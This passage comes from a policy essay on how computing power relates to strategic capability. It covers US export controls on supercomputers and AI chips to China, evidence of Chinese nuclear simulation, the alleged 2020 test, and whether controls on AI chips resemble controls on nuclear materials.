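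In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put the university and three Chinese supercomputing centres on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. The department said it believed the two Tianhe machines were being used in "nuclear explosive activities". It did not publish its evidence or say what the calculations were for. They could have concerned a new warhead, the safety of an old one or the basic physics behind both.

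The department added more Chinese supercomputer organisations in 2019 and again in 2021, when it mentioned programmes for weapons of mass destruction. By then China no longer depended on American processors for its largest machines. Sunway TaihuLight, which took the lead in the ranking in 2016, used Chinese processors. LineShine, another Chinese machine, led the ranking in June 2026.

The weapons laboratory, now called the China Academy of Engineering Physics, has been on the Entity List since 1997. In January 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that it had still obtained Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times in two and a half years. The newspaper also found at least 34 of the academy's research papers from the previous decade that mentioned American chips. Specialists told the newspaper that the research in at least seven of these papers could have applications in maintaining nuclear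 weapons.

This is better evidence of use than anything from the 1990s because it comes from the laboratory's own scientists, but it is far from showing that the chips changed a warhead. The academy does a great deal of research besides weapons design, and laboratories buy ordinary commercial chips for many purposes, from analysing experiments to running office computers. The papers were also published openly, while calculations on a particular warhead would be secret.

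Since about 2010, Chinese weapons scientists have probably had access to computers fast enough for detailed three-dimensional models. But they have only 45 or 46 test explosions to check the models against, and many of those were of large early bombs unlike the warheads China wants now. Their codes may also lag behind their computers. The House Select Committee thought Chinese software did in 1999, and Siegfried Hecker had a low opinion of Chinese computational tools in 2025.

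### Three times as many warheads

The US government estimates that China had about 200 warheads in 2019 and 600 by 2025, and will have more than 1,000 by 2030 (cited by Zhao 2026, in *The Bomb is Back*). Tong Zhao, who studies Chinese nuclear policy, attributes the growth mainly to politics. Xi Jinping wants a stronger nuclear force to counter the United States, and the armed forces had wanted one for decades. In the 1980s, Deng Xiaoping had told them to be patient and did not spend enough to ensure that China's only intercontinental missile could reliably reach the United States.

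A larger number of warheads is not evidence of better simulation, because making 400 copies of a tested warhead takes nuclear material, skilled workers and money. The Wisconsin Project's *China's Nuclear Update* (1999) estimated that China already had enough material for more than 2,000 weapons, so a lack of plutonium or uranium had not limited its arsenal either. China could have expanded the arsenal earlier if its leaders had wanted to.

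The expansion also reduces China's need for the kind of computing that the United States bought. If the estimates are right, at least two thirds of China's warheads have been built since 2019. Very few of these can have aged enough to cause concern, and China's active factories could replace a doubtful warhead with a new copy. Richard Garwin told the Chinese scientists in 1993 that replacing warheads this way was the cheaper course for a small stockpile.

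Simulation may have helped Chinese designers judge whether new machinery and materials affect devices last exploded in the 1990s, as it did at Los Alamos. China also wanted safer explosives in 1993, and may not have finished that work before the ban. How it has handled these jobs is unknown because it publishes so little. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research organisation, notes that much less is known about warhead production in China than in the United States or Russia.

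New types of weapon are also hard to interpret. A new small battlefield warhead, for example, might owe more to a test from the 1980s than to a modern supercomputer. American intelligence agencies think China may be developing low-yield battlefield weapons, which it has not produced before, and missiles with several small warheads, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. But China successfully tested a neutron bomb in September 1988 and chose not to deploy it. Ray calls this a "technology reserve", meaning that China masters a weapon and puts it aside in case it is needed.

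### The alleged test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 the State Department's Thomas DiNanno said that China had carried out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. This was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations under the test ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The department had voiced suspicions in 2020, citing extensive digging at the Lop Nur test site and signs that China might be preparing to use it year-round.

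Digging is weak evidence of a nuclear explosion, since China could also use underground chambers for subcritical experiments, which the treaty allows. Weitz's *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations* says the case for the 2020 test rests partly on two small seismic events that a monitoring station in Kazakhstan detected that day. Christopher Yeaw of the State Department estimated the yield at about 10 tons if the explosion took place in solid rock. He said the yield would be higher if China had muffled the explosion, which DiNanno accused it of doing, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*.

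In a statement to the news agency AFP, reproduced by Stealth Edit Watch, China accused the United States of trying to "fabricate excuses" for restarting its own tests. Outside specialists have found the available monitoring data inconclusive.

If China did test in 2020, its programmers could have used the results to correct their codes, making its computers more useful. One of the Chinese scientists at the 1993 meeting wanted a treaty to forbid tests below a kiloton, arguing that they could have very strong military significance.

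A test would also be evidence of the limits of simulation. By June 2020 China had been building world-leading supercomputers for a decade. If its weapons scientists still set off a nuclear explosion, at the risk of being caught breaking a treaty their government had signed, they must have wanted something they could not get from those computers.

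## Judging strategic capability by computing power

The Russian and Chinese programmes suggest that computing power can be a misleading measure of strategic strength, because the same machine might have helped one laboratory a great deal and another very little. Governments are tempted to use this measure because computers are easier to count than designers' skill or old test records. Americans now argue about selling AI chips to China in much the same terms, and some cite the old computer controls as a precedent.

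### Three premises and a procedure

The 1995 Stanford study and its 1998 follow-up started from the same three premises: an important military problem requires a fast computer, the rival can pursue that problem, and governments can control the machines.

Goodman and colleagues applied these premises by first estimating the speed of the fastest computer a rival could obtain or build despite controls. They then looked for military tasks that needed a faster one. Controls could do some good only if such tasks existed, with the limit set between the speed a rival could reach and the speed the tasks required.

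Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a mainframe rated at 189 MTOPS, but its senior scientists estimated that 0.8 MTOPS would have been just enough. Export controls in the 1990s could not have kept a computer that slow from anyone.

Submarine design was more demanding. One American project used a Cray rated at about 21,000 MTOPS to simulate how sound travels through a submarine's structure and the surrounding water. The project needed at least 2,000 runs of 10 to 20 hours each. The team saw little chance that a rival could repeat this work on uncontrolled machines, because the program ran very inefficiently on parallel computers. If the program had run well on 5,000-MTOPS machines, about twenty of them could have finished all the runs within a year. The export control's effectiveness therefore depended more on how hard the program was to adapt than on the Cray's speed.

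The premises are yes-or-no tests that help a government decide whether a control could have any effect, but not how large the effect would be. Russia clearly had the means to use fast computers for warhead design, yet the US Energy Department expected Russia to gain little from them.

### When more computing stops helping

How much a country gains from more computing power depends partly on whether computing can replace the other things it lacks, such as nuclear tests, or is useful only in combination with them. Suppose a laboratory runs computer simulations to answer questions about a warhead. If simulations can fully replace tests, the laboratory can answer as many questions as its computers have time for. If each answer also requires relevant test data, and the laboratory has data for only four questions, it can answer only four, however fast its computers are.

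| Computer runs a year | Questions answered if computing replaces tests | Questions answered if computing also needs test data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 |
| 200 | 4 | 4 |
| 400 | 8 | 4 |
| 800 | 16 | 4 |

The numbers are invented. The two cases look identical up to 200 runs. After that, the laboratory that depends on test data gains nothing from more computing, although data on a fifth question would help it at once. An outsider who sees a laboratory benefit from a faster computer therefore cannot assume that the next upgrade will help as much.

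A laboratory may also run out of questions to answer. If it had data for forty but only three remained, it would answer only three. The Energy Department saw Russia in roughly this way in 1998.

Real warhead work involves both cases. The department estimated that test data and computing could partly replace each other, but that a laboratory still needed some test data to check its computed results.

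Strategic capability depends on factories as well as data. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how Soviet submarines became much quieter in the 1980s after a Japanese and a Norwegian company illegally sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery. Without that machinery, a Soviet designer with an American supercomputer might have designed a quiet propeller that no Soviet factory could make. The Select Committee said in 1999 that China similarly needed software, weapons test data, reliable production and the ability to make complex systems work together to get the full benefit of American computers.

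*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) is a study of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. It argues that the Soviet Union obtained many key technologies anyway but fell behind because its economy could not absorb them. Chinese companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology and improving on it. If this is right, a computer sold to China today probably adds more to the country's strength than an equally advanced one would have added to the Soviet Union's.

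### Why use overstates need

Governments often judge how much computing power a task needs by what their own scientists use. This is unreliable because scientists use whatever computing power they have. Goodman and colleagues found that most programs soon outgrew a new computer, as engineers added detail or took on harder problems. Meanwhile, the minimum computing power needed for any fixed problem tended to fall because programmers found more efficient methods. The gap between what scientists use and what a task needs therefore tends to widen over time.

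Their examples from aircraft design show how much the gap can vary.

| Project | Computer used (MTOPS) | Estimated minimum (MTOPS) | Use divided by minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-117A stealth aircraft | 189 | 0.8 | about 240 |
| A competing design for a stealth bomber | 189 | 189 | 1 |
| F-22 fighter | 958 | 189 | 5 |
| A candidate for a new strike aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 | 1.4 |

No standard correction converts the first column of figures into the second. The minimums are also rough. The study gives a low figure for the F-22 but soon afterward says that such an aircraft could not be designed without high-performance computing.

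Minimums can mislead officials in the other direction, because they don't show that a faster machine often improves the work. The same study notes that engineers who get their results overnight can stay focused on one problem, try more versions and reach better designs.

It is more useful to ask what a laboratory would have to give up if it had half as much computing power. When the Energy Department asked JASON a similar question in 2003, JASON's answer was mostly delays and some unnecessary repairs. Outsiders can rarely answer this question for a foreign laboratory, but asking it at least helps distinguish important work from work that merely uses spare computing time.

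American officials seldom tried to answer that question. When the government changed its formula in 2006, Defense Department officials told GAO that assessing the effect on national security would take a lot of time and money. They also argued that many exported computers were already becoming obsolete. GAO replied that a computer no longer useful to the US government might still have military value for another country.

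### The rule of October 2022

In October 2022 the United States greatly broadened its controls on computing exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered advanced chips, the equipment for making them and parts for Chinese supercomputers. The bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing "to improve calculations in weapons design and testing", including for nuclear weapons. It also cited uses in missiles, electronic warfare and AI surveillance. The bureau justified restricting American help with chipmaking partly by pointing to the computing needed to model nuclear explosions.

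The bureau's evidence on nuclear weapons was its own 2015 statement about the two Tianhe supercomputers and an American intelligence forecast that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. Neither shows that computing had improved a warhead. The bureau's stated reasons included no estimate of how much the calculations had improved Chinese weapons.

The rule defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical speed of at least 100 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet (a cube about 35 feet on each side). Because of the size limit, machines scattered across many sites don't count as one supercomputer.

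A limit of 100 petaflops is very high for warhead work, at about 1,700 times the peak speed of TERA-10, the computer France was using when its TNA warhead entered service. A Chinese laboratory could therefore do comparable calculations on a machine far below the limit, although known weapons laboratories already needed a licence for American parts. The limit makes more sense as an attempt to hold back China's largest computers, whatever their purpose. It had not succeeded by June 2026, when China's LineShine ran at about 22 times the limit on the main ranking test.

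The definition also covers computers built for AI. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Washington think tank IFP, argues that the Chinese company Tencent very likely broke the rule by using Nvidia's H20 chips in a facility that trained a large model. It says the same of the computer on which DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model. The rule, which the bureau had justified partly by citing nuclear weapons, thus became a way to restrict AI.

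### Why one rating cannot measure both uses

Weapons codes and AI models need different levels of numerical precision. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant decimal digits, a 32-bit number about 7 and a typical 16-bit number only 2 or 3. Weapons codes rely mainly on 64-bit arithmetic because each time step starts from the result of the last, so small rounding errors can build up.

Suppose the temperature in one cell starts at 1,000 units and rises by 0.1 at every step. After 10,000 steps it should be 2,000. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, 1,000.1 rounds to 1,000 at every step, so the temperature never changes. With 64-bit numbers, the same calculation gives the right answer to many decimal places.

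AI models tolerate rounding much better. Their answers depend on billions of numbers, and a small error in any one of them usually makes little difference. Designers can therefore fit more low-precision arithmetic units into an AI chip, which also has less data to move for each number.

The following figures are invented, but they show why a single rating fails.

| | 64-bit speed | 16-bit speed |
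|---|---|---|
| Computer A | 100 petaflops | 400 petaflops |
| Computer B | 10 petaflops | 4,000 petaflops |

If both computers reached these speeds in practice, A would run a 64-bit weapons code ten times faster than B but a 16-bit AI program at a tenth of B's speed. A rating based on 64-bit speed would underrate B for AI, and one based on 16-bit speed would overrate it for weapons work. MTOPS allowed for the length of the numbers but still reduced performance to one figure. The 2006 formula counted only high-precision arithmetic, so it would have missed most of an AI chip's value.

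National totals are even harder to interpret. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026) puts China's total computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025, nominally equal to about 880 El Capitans. But El Capitan's figure is for 64-bit arithmetic on one machine, while the Chinese total covers many data centres, and the project does not give its numerical precision. The ratio therefore does not show how much computing China's weapons scientists had compared with their American counterparts.

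The two uses still overlap. Programmers can combine several low-precision operations to get a more precise result, though this is slower, and parts of a weapons calculation may need less precision than others. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo et al., 2026) reports impressive growth in both the computing and memory performance of Nvidia's chips. Weapons codes spend much of their time waiting for memory, so an AI chip could help them more than one would expect from its 64-bit speed alone.

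### AI chips and the 1990s precedent

In January 2026 the Trump administration cleared the way for Nvidia to sell China the H200, then its second most powerful AI chip. Matt Pottinger, a White House adviser on Asia in Trump's first term, told Congress that the sales would strengthen China's military in everything "from nuclear weapons to cyber", according to BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers*. At the same hearing, Oren Cass, an economist at the think tank American Compass, quoted the administration's own statement that advanced computing for AI enabled "novel military capabilities".

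Some supporters of controls compare the chips with nuclear material. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, because they are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain and AI performance depends mainly on computing power. It argues that export controls on the ingredients of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have helped make catastrophes rare.

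James Lewis draws the opposite lesson from the computer controls of the 1990s. In *H200*, published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, he writes that buyers could get around the MTOPS limits by combining slower chips, and that rapid progress kept making the limits obsolete. He also thinks the controls encouraged China to build its own chip industry, and expects the new controls to do the same.

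Lewis is right about how quickly the old limits became outdated, but the precedent applies less well to the supply of AI chips. In the 1990s, people could build fast computers with ordinary processors that factories made by the million. Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, so governments can probably control them better than they could control desktop processors. It is also hard to tell how much of China's chip industry resulted from the controls, since China was already building its own supercomputers in the 1990s.

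Rakesh Kumar, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, argues in *China does not need Nvidia chips in the AI war* (2025) that better chips only make AI cheaper, and that China can save money in other ways, such as through software, cheaper energy and better connections between chips. Soviet weapons scientists had likewise made up for slow computers with good mathematics. Kumar also saw signs that the benefits of the most advanced models were levelling off, but the rapid progress of 2026 has not supported this.

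### Does AI depend more on computing?

AI depends on computing more directly than warhead design did. Developers have found that a model's general performance improves fairly predictably as they train it with more computing. Once a model is trained, a country with ten times as many suitable chips can run about ten times as many copies of it. A faster computer let warhead designers run more calculations but did not increase the number of designers.

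AI developers can also test their products as often as they like, for example by giving a new model thousands of problems and counting the correct answers. Warhead designers under the test ban cannot find out whether a new device works. A shortage of test data limited the value of computers to China's weapons laboratory, but most AI work faces no comparable shortage. Military uses are a partial exception, because realistic combat data are scarce and mistakes may become apparent only in war.

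Data, algorithms and skilled people still matter, and they keep reducing the computing power a given result requires. As an illustration, if the cost of a given result fell 13-fold a year, one that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. Even a much slower fall would seriously weaken the comparison between computing power and uranium, because the amount of uranium a bomb needs has not fallen comparably.

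A limit on chips can therefore delay a particular AI capability but is unlikely to prevent it for long. The value of the delay depends on the use. A warhead only has to work, so a country that gets one five years late still has a deterrent. An AI system that looks for weaknesses in an enemy's software has to compete with the latest systems defending that software, so last year's model may be of little use. Delaying such systems is a better argument for chip controls than the comparison with nuclear weapons, because it does not require computing to be indispensable.

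The Internet Governance Project doubts that even a lead in AI would matter much. It rejects the idea of a race like the one for the atomic bomb, in which the winner gains supreme power, and thinks a lead of six or nine months in chips would hardly decide a war. It cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a country gains more from using a technology throughout its economy than from inventing it first. If Ding is right, the number of chips a country has may still matter, but so do the companies and workers who use them.

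### What outsiders can control and count

The third premise remains uncertain for AI chips. Controls depend on governments' ability to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect smuggling through other countries and stop buyers from combining weaker chips or renting stronger ones. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Renting is already important. The Internet Governance Project reports that by March 2026 the Chinese company ByteDance was working with a cloud provider in Malaysia on a project with about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which a count of the chips inside China would miss.

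Controls can also make a rival's computers harder to count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that China stopped submitting machines to the main world ranking in 2022, after several announcements led to American sanctions. LineShine later appeared there, but a government that relies on published rankings may still underestimate the computing power of a rival that has reason to hide its machines.

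The United States has also extended its export controls from chips to AI models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a framework, since rescinded, that restricted exports of the most advanced closed models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A later letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person.

Controls of this kind resemble guarding weapons codes and test data more than limiting computer sales. A country that stole a model's weights would still need enough chips to run the model, but it would not have to pay for the training. Stolen codes and test data could similarly have saved China much computing in the 1990s.
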